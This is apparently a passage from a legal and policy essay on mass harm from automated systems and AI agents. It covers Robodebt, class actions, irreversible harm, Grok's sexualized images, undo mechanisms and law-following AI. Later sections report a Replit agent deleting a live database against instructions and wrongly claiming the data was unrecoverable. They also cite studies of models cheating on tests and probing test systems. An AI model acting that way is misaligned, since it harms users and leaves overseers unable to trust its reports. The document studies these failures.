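The class action would have been a poor investment for any one victim. By the time the case settled, the government had promised refunds, so the claim was mainly for interest. The A$112 million settlement came to less than A$300 for each of the roughly 394,000 people who stood to benefit, and the A$8.4 million in legal costs came to about A$21 each. Murphy doubted that an outside investor would have funded the case. He thought it could go ahead only because Gordon Legal agreed to work unpaid unless it won and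 to cover the claimants' costs if they lost. He also saw little evidence that officials had known the system was unlawful, and suggested that a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy.

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), then found documents that the lawyers in the class action had never seen. It published its report, with 57 recommendations, on July 7, 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the report's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The welfare department's lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later left out the warning and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

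The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister responsible for welfare policy and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. It also found that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Both men rejected the findings against them. In the Commission's view, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the system at the start of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent, but the system ran for almost three more years.

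The new documents supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). This time people had to register, and about 34% did. That is far above the typical American rate, but the case had been in the news for years. Beach thought some people had probably not registered because they struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Any unspent compensation will go back to the government.

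Eligible members can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an individual assessment that may pay more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, thirteen years after the first notices. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which is more than the total it demanded in debts. Two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving notices spoke at the final hearing.

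Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. The Commission described it as a rigid set of coded rules that would stay in place until a person changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, so it was not an AI agent. Officials had years to stop it, so speed was not the difficulty either. The case is evidence for the second and third premises of the argument against after-the-fact law, that one fault reaches many people and that few of them claim. It also shows that a tribunal can decide case after case correctly while the rule that produced them keeps producing more.

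### Class actions in the United States

American courts allow a class action for damages only if the questions members share outweigh those that differ from person to person. Robodebt would pass that test easily, because one formula produced every debt. If an AI agent writes a slightly different message to each person, the company can more easily argue that every case is different. The victims would then need the agent's records to show that the same fault produced the messages.

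Even when one obvious fault affects a whole class, most of its members may be unable to sue. TransUnion, a large American credit bureau, sold businesses an alert that checked only customers' first and last names against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after receiving such an alert. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with false alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only 1,853 of them could sue in federal court over the alerts. TransUnion had not sent the other 6,332 people's reports to businesses, so the Court found that they had suffered no "concrete harm".

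The collection agency's agent made a similar mistake when it matched people by name and birth year. The retired teacher lost $180 and could clearly sue. Many of the people who deleted the email might fail the Supreme Court's test, although a state court could still hear their claims if state law allowed it. If only those who paid can sue, the company has much less reason to fix a fault that could hurt many more people than it has so far.

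Companies can also use contracts to prevent class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. Their contract required them to bring disputes individually in arbitration, a private hearing outside the courts. The Supreme Court held that federal law prevented California from refusing to enforce such terms. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that almost no one would sue individually over $30.

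An arbitration clause does not usually bind people who never agreed to it. But many companies with a large customer base include one in their standard terms, so some of the people an agent harms may have agreed to one when they signed up for another of the company's products. The company will probably argue that the clause covers the dispute.

### Collective actions in Europe

European law relies more on organizations than on individual claimants. Since June 2023, the EU's Representative Actions Directive has required member states to let approved bodies, such as consumer groups, sue on behalf of consumers when a company breaks certain EU laws, including the GDPR. These bodies can seek an order to stop the conduct, compensation, or both. *Opportunities and difficulties for strategic litigation to advance digital rights*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, predicts that the directive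 will open new ways to enforce digital rights, but says the requirements for bringing a mass claim may make some of them unusable.

A country's most important procedural choice may be whether group cases are opt-out or opt-in. An opt-out case covers everyone affected except those who ask to leave, while an opt-in case covers only those who sign up. When the British consumer group Which? brought an opt-in case over price-fixing of football shirts in 2007, about 130 people joined, though many thousands had bought the shirts. The Netherlands allows opt-out cases, and the law firm Freshfields warns technology companies that a single Dutch action can create "massive exposure".

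England has moved the other way for data claims. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer advocate tried to sue on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked without consent. The UK Supreme Court refused to let the case proceed as a claim for a uniform sum per person because, as in *TransUnion*, a breach of the rules was not enough without proof of damage to each person. That proof is hardest to provide when the harm is small and the company holds the records.

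### Suits by public authorities

A public authority can act even if no single victim lost enough to sue. It can add up the $30 losses, demand the company's records and ask for one order covering everyone. An arbitration clause between a company and its customers does not bind the authority. If it recovers money and has a list of victims, it can mail them checks, which was the method that performed best in the table above.

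American authorities also face limits. For decades, the FTC used one statute to win refunds directly in federal court. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this statute allowed only injunctions. The agency can still get money back, but in many cases it must first go through a longer proceeding of its own. It also has to choose which cases to bring, and an agency with the staff for a few dozen large cases a year will not pursue most $30 million frauds, let alone honest mistakes of that size.

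Robodebt exposes another weakness, because the authority itself was the wrongdoer. The state had the victims' addresses, the records of every debt and a legal department, and it used them to collect the debts. Private lawyers and an independent inquiry had to challenge and investigate the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that the government consider giving a separate body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that it publish the rules and algorithms so that outside experts could examine them. Both measures would let auditors or experts find a shared fault without waiting for victims to complain.

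### When claiming becomes cheap

AI could also make small claims worth filing. If software can detect a violation, draft the claim and send it for $2 instead of $400, a victim with a 10% chance of recovering $30 would gain $1 on average by filing (10% × $30 − $2). All one million victims of the billing agent would then have a reason to file.

Something like this happened in Austria in 2022. Many websites load Google's free fonts from Google's servers, which sends each visitor's IP address to Google. That January, a court in Munich ruled that this violated the GDPR and awarded a visitor €100. KPMG Law advised website owners to avoid the problem by storing the fonts on their own servers. An Austrian lawyer then used automated tools to find sites that had not done so, and sent their operators letters demanding €190 each.

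Merane and Stremitzer (2025), in *Automated Private Enforcement*, measured the effect by tracking 1,517,429 websites in 32 European countries over two years. They compared the change in Austria with the change elsewhere to cancel out Europe-wide trends. Within three months, the share of Austrian sites breaking the rule fell by 22.7 percentage points, or nearly half. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, also titled *Automated Private Enforcement*, the letters also changed the behavior of sites that had not received one.

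This is strong evidence that cheap claims can deter violations even when each victim loses little. But the result depended heavily on the kind of violation. A program could detect it from outside by reading a page's code, the law was fairly clear after the Munich ruling, and the repair took little work. A false debt notice, by contrast, goes to one person's inbox, and software can't recognize it as false without knowing what that person owes. Automated claiming would probably work better against hidden fees on public websites than against mistakes in private correspondence.

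The Austrian campaign was also unpopular, understandably. Sending a visitor's internet address to Google does the visitor very little harm, and many of the recipients were small businesses. For some of them, paying €190 was cheaper than asking a lawyer whether they had to, and it would have been cheaper even if the claim had been baseless. Austrian prosecutors investigated the lawyer, and in 2023 the Munich court rejected similar claims by someone who had used a program to visit websites in search of violations. Max Planck Law warns that when a legal threat costs almost nothing to send, a rule can quickly go from unenforced to overenforced.

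After the food delivery company DoorDash required its couriers to arbitrate disputes individually, lawyers filed thousands of individual demands at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the company to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, which exposed it to millions of dollars in filing fees. Some companies have since rewritten their arbitration clauses to process similar claims in batches.

Courts would find so many claims harder to handle. If each of the million victims filed a $30 claim and a judge spent ten minutes on each, the cases would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 judges. Poor drafting would add to the time. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, most often citations of nonexistent cases. Many of these filings came from people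 without a lawyer, who stand to gain most from cheap drafting. Judges and opponents take far longer to check an invented citation than the software takes to generate it.

Making lawsuits cheaper to file helps companies as well as victims. American debt collectors learned to file lawsuits in bulk long before current AI systems existed. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that debt suits in US state courts had grown from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. In places with data, more than 70% ended in a default judgment, usually because the defendant never responded. Fewer than one defendant in ten had a lawyer. A collection agency whose AI agent can write 40,000 false notices overnight could also have it prepare 40,000 lawsuits, and courts might then order people who ignored the emailed notices to pay.

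Filing a million separate claims also wastes the one advantage of a correlated error, which is that a court needs to decide only once whether the agent's rule was lawful. Automated tools may help more by finding the other victims and showing that their cases match, so that one lawyer or public authority can bring a single claim for the whole group.

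## Harm that no judgment can undo

Even if every victim could sue for free and win within a week, a court could not undo some harms. It can order the collection agency to repay the retired teacher's $180 with interest, but it cannot make a stranger forget a diagnosis that the agent emailed to the wrong address.

| Harm | What a remedy can restore | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken | The full sum, with interest | Little, unless the victim needed it at the time |
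| Deleted file with a backup | The file as it was when the backup ran | Any changes since then |
| Deleted file without a backup | A substitute, if somebody can recreate it | The original, such as a family photograph |
| Leaked secret | Security, if the secret is a password the owner can change | Privacy, if the secret is a diagnosis |
| Circulated intimate image | Removal of the copies somebody finds | Control over the other copies and over who has seen them |
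| Death | Nothing | A life |

A harm can move down this table over time. If an agent wrongly freezes a tenant's bank account, the tenant is short of money at first and may face eviction by the end of the month. An email may be harmless until someone opens it, which could happen within ten minutes.

### What courts call irreparable

Courts call a harm irreparable when a later award of money would not adequately compensate for it. This meaning, which matters for injunctions before trial, differs from the everyday one. A company that loses its customers' goodwill may regain it in a few years, but judges often treat the loss as irreparable because it is hard to measure. A loss of money usually does not qualify, even when the sum is too small for the victim ever to sue over, because a court can order repayment.

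When someone is killed, American law usually gives the family two claims, one for what the person suffered before dying and one for what the relatives lost, such as income and companionship. The money can support the household, but none of it reaches the person who was killed. Most states award nothing for the years that person would have enjoyed, so damages for the death of a retired person without dependents can be low. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented by a safety measure at more than $13 million. Where damages fall far below that figure, a company that weighs the cost of a precaution against the damages it expects to pay will spend too little on preventing deaths.

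Exposure is also hard to undo. Since 2022, federal law has let Americans claim a fixed $150,000 from someone who disclosed an intimate picture of them without consent. The victim does not have to put a price on the loss, but the money does not retrieve the picture. Removal is rarely complete. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in such material or associated with it, 46 of them women. For 26 members, search engines still listed records from sites that had gone offline, in some cases because the authorities had seized them.

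### The value of waiting

Economists have a precise account of why permanent harm calls for more caution than repairable harm. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness now or decide later, when people will know more about the land's value. Because development is permanent, a planner can use that new information only by waiting. Arrow and Fisher showed that the planner should therefore preserve more land than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks.

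The same reasoning applies to an agent that is about to delete a large archive. Deleting it now saves the agent's operator $10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the archive is another firm's only copy of its records and that the firm would lose $60,000. The agent could instead wait a week while someone finds out who owns the files. Waiting reduces the saving to $8,000 but establishes whether the archive is another firm's only copy.

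| | Act now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| The loss of 60 is permanent | 10 − (0.1 × 60) = 4 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| The loss can be repaired for 5 | 10 − (0.1 × 5) = 9.5 | 8 − (0.1 × 5) = 7.5 |

In the first row, waiting is better because the agent leaves the archive alone in the one case in ten where deleting it would be a disaster. In the second row, a backup exists and restoring it costs 5. Deleting the files is then worthwhile whoever owns them, so waiting a week only costs money. With these numbers, waiting is better once the possible permanent loss exceeds 28.

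The calculation doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to delete the archive. A clerk who needed all afternoon would have the same reason to wait, and an agent that could easily restore the files would have no such reason, even if it deleted them in a millisecond. Speed alone therefore cannot justify a pause the way irreversibility can, but it makes selective pausing more important. If a person needed two minutes to review each action, checking all 2 million daily actions of a large agent system would take about 67,000 hours. If one action in a thousand is irreversible, checking only those would take about 67 hours, or a day's work for eight or nine people.

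A pause helps only if somebody learns something from it. If nobody investigates during the week and the agent then deletes the archive anyway, the result is worth 2 (8 − 6), less than acting at once. Waiting can also cause permanent harm. A security agent that sees an intruder copying patient records should cut the connection immediately, because it can restore the connection later but cannot retrieve the records.

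The table also counts the other firm's loss in full. An operator that expects never to pay for that loss compares 10 with 8 and deletes the archive today. It therefore has no reason to build in a pause, even when the calculation shows that a pause is worthwhile for everyone together.

### Grok's sexualized images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A user could make the request in a public post, and Grok's account then posted the altered picture publicly. Grok was not acting entirely on its own, because users made the requests, but no person approved the pictures before they appeared. The people in the photographs were third parties, and some were children.

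The editing feature appeared on December 29, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

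To estimate how many were sexualized, the *Times* ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify women and the other to identify sexual content. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualized. It applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images and estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

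The Center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and counts anyone shown in underwear or swimwear. Other counts support the same order of magnitude. A researcher who tracked Grok's account for 24 hours found about 6,700 sexualized images an hour (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026)). At that rate, the total over nine days would be 1.4 million. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud examined a separate set of 20,000 images, most from before the surge, and found people in minimal clothing in 53%. None of these methods can detect consent, so nobody knows how many of the people pictured had agreed.

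The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and used that count to estimate a total of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any errors in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At the rate the *Times* estimated, Grok posted that many sexualized images about every five hours.

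X first restricted the feature on January 8, ten days after it appeared, by limiting image generation on Grok's account to paying users. On January 14 it announced that the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that Grok then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards, and that its separate app and website still produced sexual images in private.

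Governments responded over a much longer period:

| Date (2026) | Official response |
|---|---|
| January 2 | India gives X 72 hours to report on what it has done |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |
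| March | EU governments and the European Parliament each propose banning AI systems that make such images |
| May | Their negotiators agree on a ban |
| July 27 | The ban becomes law |
| October 14 | Ofcom announces that it has begun deciding whether X broke the law |
| December 2 | The EU ban starts to apply |

The two national blocks were the fastest compulsory measures, and they came after X's first restriction. India's demand and the public outcry may well have hastened that restriction, so official pressure probably did more in the first two weeks than the table shows. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). More than nine months after the images spread, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had failed to meet its legal duties (The News International,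 *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, and some images from deleted posts remained available to anyone with their direct web address, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X could fix both problems on its own servers, but it cannot delete a copy that somebody has saved to a phone.

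Rules on removal have the same weakness. The United States and Britain now require platforms to take such images down within 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues point out that the EU sets no fixed deadline. At the rate the *Times* estimated, Grok would have posted another 400,000 sexualized images before a 48-hour deadline for removing the first one passed. Victims also have to find the images and report them.

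### The European ban

The ban applies before harm occurs, by restricting which systems companies may offer. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the agreement to the outrage over Grok.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans companies from offering an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The law's suggested measures include filters and training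 the model to refuse. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the images. Similar rules apply to child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban would not have covered many of Grok's edits to pictures of adults. It excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that do not show intimate parts or sexual activity, and a large share of the edits put women in bikinis or underwear.

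The ban has also had a slow start. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that, on the ban's first day, nine of the ten most visited sites for undressing people in photographs were still open to users in Germany and Italy. People in the EU had used the ten sites 6.3 million times in October. The reporters tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. None refused the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. Because the person was invented, the test does not prove that the sites broke the law. However, their main safeguard seems to be a box that users tick to confirm consent, which anyone can do falsely.

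A before-the-fact rule can prevent irreversible harm only if companies expect somebody to enforce it. National governments have to enforce much of the ban, and 81 members of the European Parliament complained in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) asks whether Europe needed another rule, since the Digital Services Act should already have helped prevent the Grok episode.

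### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, and in January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Ramakrishnan counts both cases among the first major group of injury suits over general-purpose AI models.

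Any payment comes too late for the two boys, but the suits may have protected other teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character Technologies stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both companies made these changes before any verdict, but they were also under pressure from lawmakers and the press, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

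### Making digital acts reversible

Many agent actions are irreversible only because nobody built a way to reverse them. A company can keep backups, so that a deletion hides a file for 30 days before destroying it. It can delay execution, as Gmail does by holding each message for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can press "undo send". It can also give the affected person time to cancel, or release a new system to a few people at a time.

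With a staged release, the collection agency would have sent 100 notices on the first day, 1,000 on the second and the rest later in the week. If complaints had exposed the fault after the second batch, 1,100 people would have received a false notice instead of 40,000.

Each method depends on someone using the extra time. Robodebt gave people a chance to object before it raised a debt, but it treated silence as agreement. A waiting period protects third parties much better if the action lapses unless someone confirms it.

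Backups can also fail. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database by mistake, and the company then found that none of its five backup and copying methods was working reliably. It recovered most of the data only because someone had happened to make a copy six hours earlier.

An AI agent may be wrong about which of its actions are reversible. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. The agent's error about recovery did no lasting harm, but an agent that wrongly treats data as backed up could delete the only copy without pausing.

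### Undo mechanisms for agents

Researchers have started to build ways of reversing an agent's actions into the software that runs it. *GoEX*, a 2024 design by Patil and colleagues, lets an agent act first and a person check afterwards. The person can undo an action if it is reversible, and the system limits the possible damage from actions that are not.

In *STRATUS*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. If a repair makes the system worse, the software reverses it and the agents try another. STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two sets of tests. An undo function can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer, because the agent risks less when it tries something that might fail.

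Making an AI agent's file changes reversible can add little delay. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), Yan saved a copy of the system's files before each risky command and restored it if the command failed. Every restoration in the tests succeeded, and the protection added about 1.8 seconds, or 14.5%, to each operation. Commercial tools offer something similar but may cover less. Since September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has saved a user's files before each edit, but its rewind function does not restore a file that the agent deleted with a system command instead of its editing tool.

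All of these systems reverse changes on computers that the operator controls. *Atomix*, a 2026 design by Mohammadi and colleagues, deals with actions that reach other people. If an action can wait, the software holds it back until the agent's plan is settled. Otherwise, it records the action and runs a compensating one if the plan fails. A refund comes close to reversing a payment, but when the action was an email accusing someone of theft, the software sends an apology after the recipient has read the accusation.

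Undo mechanisms therefore work well for the upper rows of the table of harms and poorly for the rest. They can restore money and files, but not secrecy or a life. Even where they work, the operator decides when to use them and may not know that a third party has been harmed. Restoring yesterday's database can also erase genuine orders that other customers placed today, and a backup of private material is one more copy that somebody could leak.

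A staged release would have reduced the number of images Grok posted, but the harm from those it did post would still have been irreversible. If X had offered the editing feature to one user in a hundred, and those users had behaved like everyone else, Grok would have posted about 4,900 images a day instead of 490,000. About 2,000 of them would have been sexualized images of women. X could have withdrawn the feature after a single day, but Grok could have protected the women in those 2,000 images only by refusing the requests or holding the images back before posting them.

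## How protection is built into an agent, and how reliable it is

An AI agent can check for harm to other people before each action, as fast as it acts. Suppose the collection agency gives an agent that makes these checks the same file of unpaid medical bills and the same instruction to recover what it can.

### One request, step by step

The agent starts by working out whom its next action could affect. One bill belongs to a Maria Lopez born in 1958, and the address search returns two women with that name and birth year. At most one of them owes the money, so at least one is a third party whom a demand for $180 could harm.

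The agent next considers whether writing to both women would be lawful. The debt collection statute forbids false statements about a debt, and at least one of the two letters would include a false statement. The agent then considers whether anyone could reverse the action. Nobody can recall an email once someone has read it, but a correction sent within ten days would reach most people before they paid.

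Depending on the answers, the agent proceeds, asks or declines. If only one person matches a bill, it sends the notice. For the two women, it asks an employee for another detail, such as a former address, and works through the rest of the file while it waits. If the manager tells it instead to write to both women and see who pays, it declines.

Asking helps the two women only if the person who answers can do something useful. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, lists what effective oversight requires: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. An employee who gets 500 questions a day and sees only a name and a balance for each will probably approve them all.

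The agent can most easily go wrong at the start, when it searches for a person. It can weigh harm only to people it has identified. If the search returns one woman and she is the wrong one, the agent has no sign of a mistake, so it sends a false demand however well it understands the law.

### Training, principles, instructions and software

An agent's tendency to look for third parties comes from training. A developer scores many of the model's responses and adjusts the model to give more responses like the ones that score well. Every copy of the trained model has this tendency, including downloaded copies, although people who download a model can retrain it to remove its limits.

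Written principles influence an agent's training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution, a document describing how its model Claude should behave, to create artificial training examples and rank possible responses. Claude does not need to look up the document before each action because this training has already changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Correcting a bad principle may therefore require more training.

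An operator can change an agent's instructions in minutes. The agency, for example, could add a line forbidding notices when more than one person matches. Such instructions help, but agents don't always follow them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and stronger warnings made four models cheat more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the testing system. Agents sometimes break an instruction while citing it in their reasoning, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

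A separate program can also sit between the agent and the email system and block any notice for which the search returned two people. Such a check does not depend on the model's judgment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes to the surrounding software cut cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. Kouremetis's strictest instructions cut cheating by 74%. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but an operator who can add a software check has little reason to rely on instructions alone. A software check works only against problems that somebody anticipated.

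### What developers tell their models

Anthropic relies mostly on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons, and otherwise explains what Claude should weigh and why. Shany observes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, though the constitution also ranks priorities and gives many examples.

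Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that Claude deals with people on a massive scale, and that because all copies of a model share the same weights, their choices are highly correlated and "consistent mistakes compound". It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best overall. For the collection agent, this means choosing one policy for every search that returns two people, since the other copies will probably make the same choice.

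Anthropic wants Claude to consider how severe and reversible a possible harm would be and how many people it would affect. On long unsupervised tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, for example by making reversible choices. It should be especially careful before a potentially destructive action, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Arrow and Fisher's analysis of irreversible decisions supports the same advice.

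OpenAI's Model Spec (December 18, 2025 version) depends more on a ranking of instructions, in which OpenAI's own rules outrank an operator's instructions, and an operator's outrank a user's. OpenAI's rules require the model to comply with applicable laws, so the agency could not authorize false notices by rewording its instructions. OpenAI also wants agents to work within an agreed scope of autonomy, including which side effects are acceptable, and to keep side effects small.

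Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the code is not yet evidence of how Microsoft's agents behave.

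Human control does not always protect third parties. The manager who wants to write to both women controls the agent, and an agent that puts obedience first will send both letters unless another rule forbids it. OpenAI's requirement to obey the law is one such rule. Anthropic asks Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for, which would also rule out a legal but harmful letter.

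### Law-following AI

Some legal scholars would make the law itself the main limit on what an agent does. In the 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose agents that serve the people they work for but refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They also want the law to place duties on the agents themselves. (Ramakrishnan is the same scholar who argues for negligence liability.)

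They contrast this design with an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when the likely penalty for its principal outweighs the gain. A henchman would avoid an easily traced crime, but liability would do little to deter it from causing small, scattered harms. If a false notice brings in $180 and only one victim in a thousand ever sues, the henchman sends it. A law-following agent refuses to send it even if nobody is likely to find out.

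The article gives priority to obeying central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and does not require agents to obey every law perfectly. It leaves open whether an agent may sometimes do something it judges might be illegal. The authors think the argument for requiring this design is strongest where agents replace government officials, and they are unsure when to require it elsewhere. An automated welfare system like Robodebt would therefore be a central case, while a private collection agency might not be covered.

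Earlier proposals for law-following machines usually required programmers to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because language models can read ordinary legal text and use search tools to find current statutes and court decisions. The collection agent could look up the debt collection statute and apply its ban on false statements to the two letters, even if no one had written a rule about shared names.

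According to the article, agents should be able to consult lawyers in hard cases. In Robodebt, an agent that relied only on published law would have missed the tribunal's unpublished rulings against income averaging. An agent that asked the welfare department's lawyers would have heard their warning, but it would still have needed to refuse officials who told it to continue.

The article leaves open how an agent should decide when the law is uncertain enough to ask a lawyer. Even a high threshold could produce a lot of work. If one action in 10,000 raised a question, an agent system that took 2 million actions a day would send lawyers 200 questions daily. At 15 minutes each, the questions would take 50 hours to answer, or a day's work for six or seven lawyers.

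Anyone who wanted to deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting would have to demonstrate that it follows the law before receiving permission. The paper also considers technical measures that would keep henchmen off large computing systems. These are before-the-fact rules, but they regulate the agent's own behavior.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists several advantages of using law instead of moral values. Democratically enacted laws have more legitimacy than a company's principles. Laws also come from a limited set of recognized sources, their prohibitions are usually clearer, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

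Law leaves gaps, however. A Grok that followed only the EU's ban on AI undressing tools could still have put women in bikinis without their consent. An agent with a general principle against humiliating strangers could have refused. Anthropic's constitution treats conscience as a backstop for cases where the law would permit something terrible. Developers can use both legal rules and general principles, but both depend on the same model's judgment, so one flaw in that judgment could defeat both.

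### Legal checks outside the model

A legal check can also run outside the model, when the agent tries to act. Blycha and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme of this kind, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026. Each agent in their public registry would carry a "smart legal instrument", a set of legal terms cryptographically tied to the agent. When the agent tried to act, separate software would evaluate those terms along with the legislation and court decisions then in force. The responsible person could also revoke the agent's authority.

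Some terms would be simple enough to write as exact rules. A clause could block any debt notice if the address search returned more than one person, or stop an agent from spending more than $500. Other terms would require the software to interpret language, for example to judge whether a letter is misleading. If another language model does that interpreting, it may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

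An outside check doesn't depend on the agent being trustworthy. It could stop an agent that would break the law for its user from sending an illegal letter, and a correction to a shared clause could apply to agents built on different models without retraining them. But the check can assess only the information it receives. If the agent asks to send a letter to Maria Lopez with the correct name and balance, the check may approve it as a lawful demand even though the letter is going to the wrong woman. The agent is more likely than the check to have the bill, the search results and any earlier complaints.

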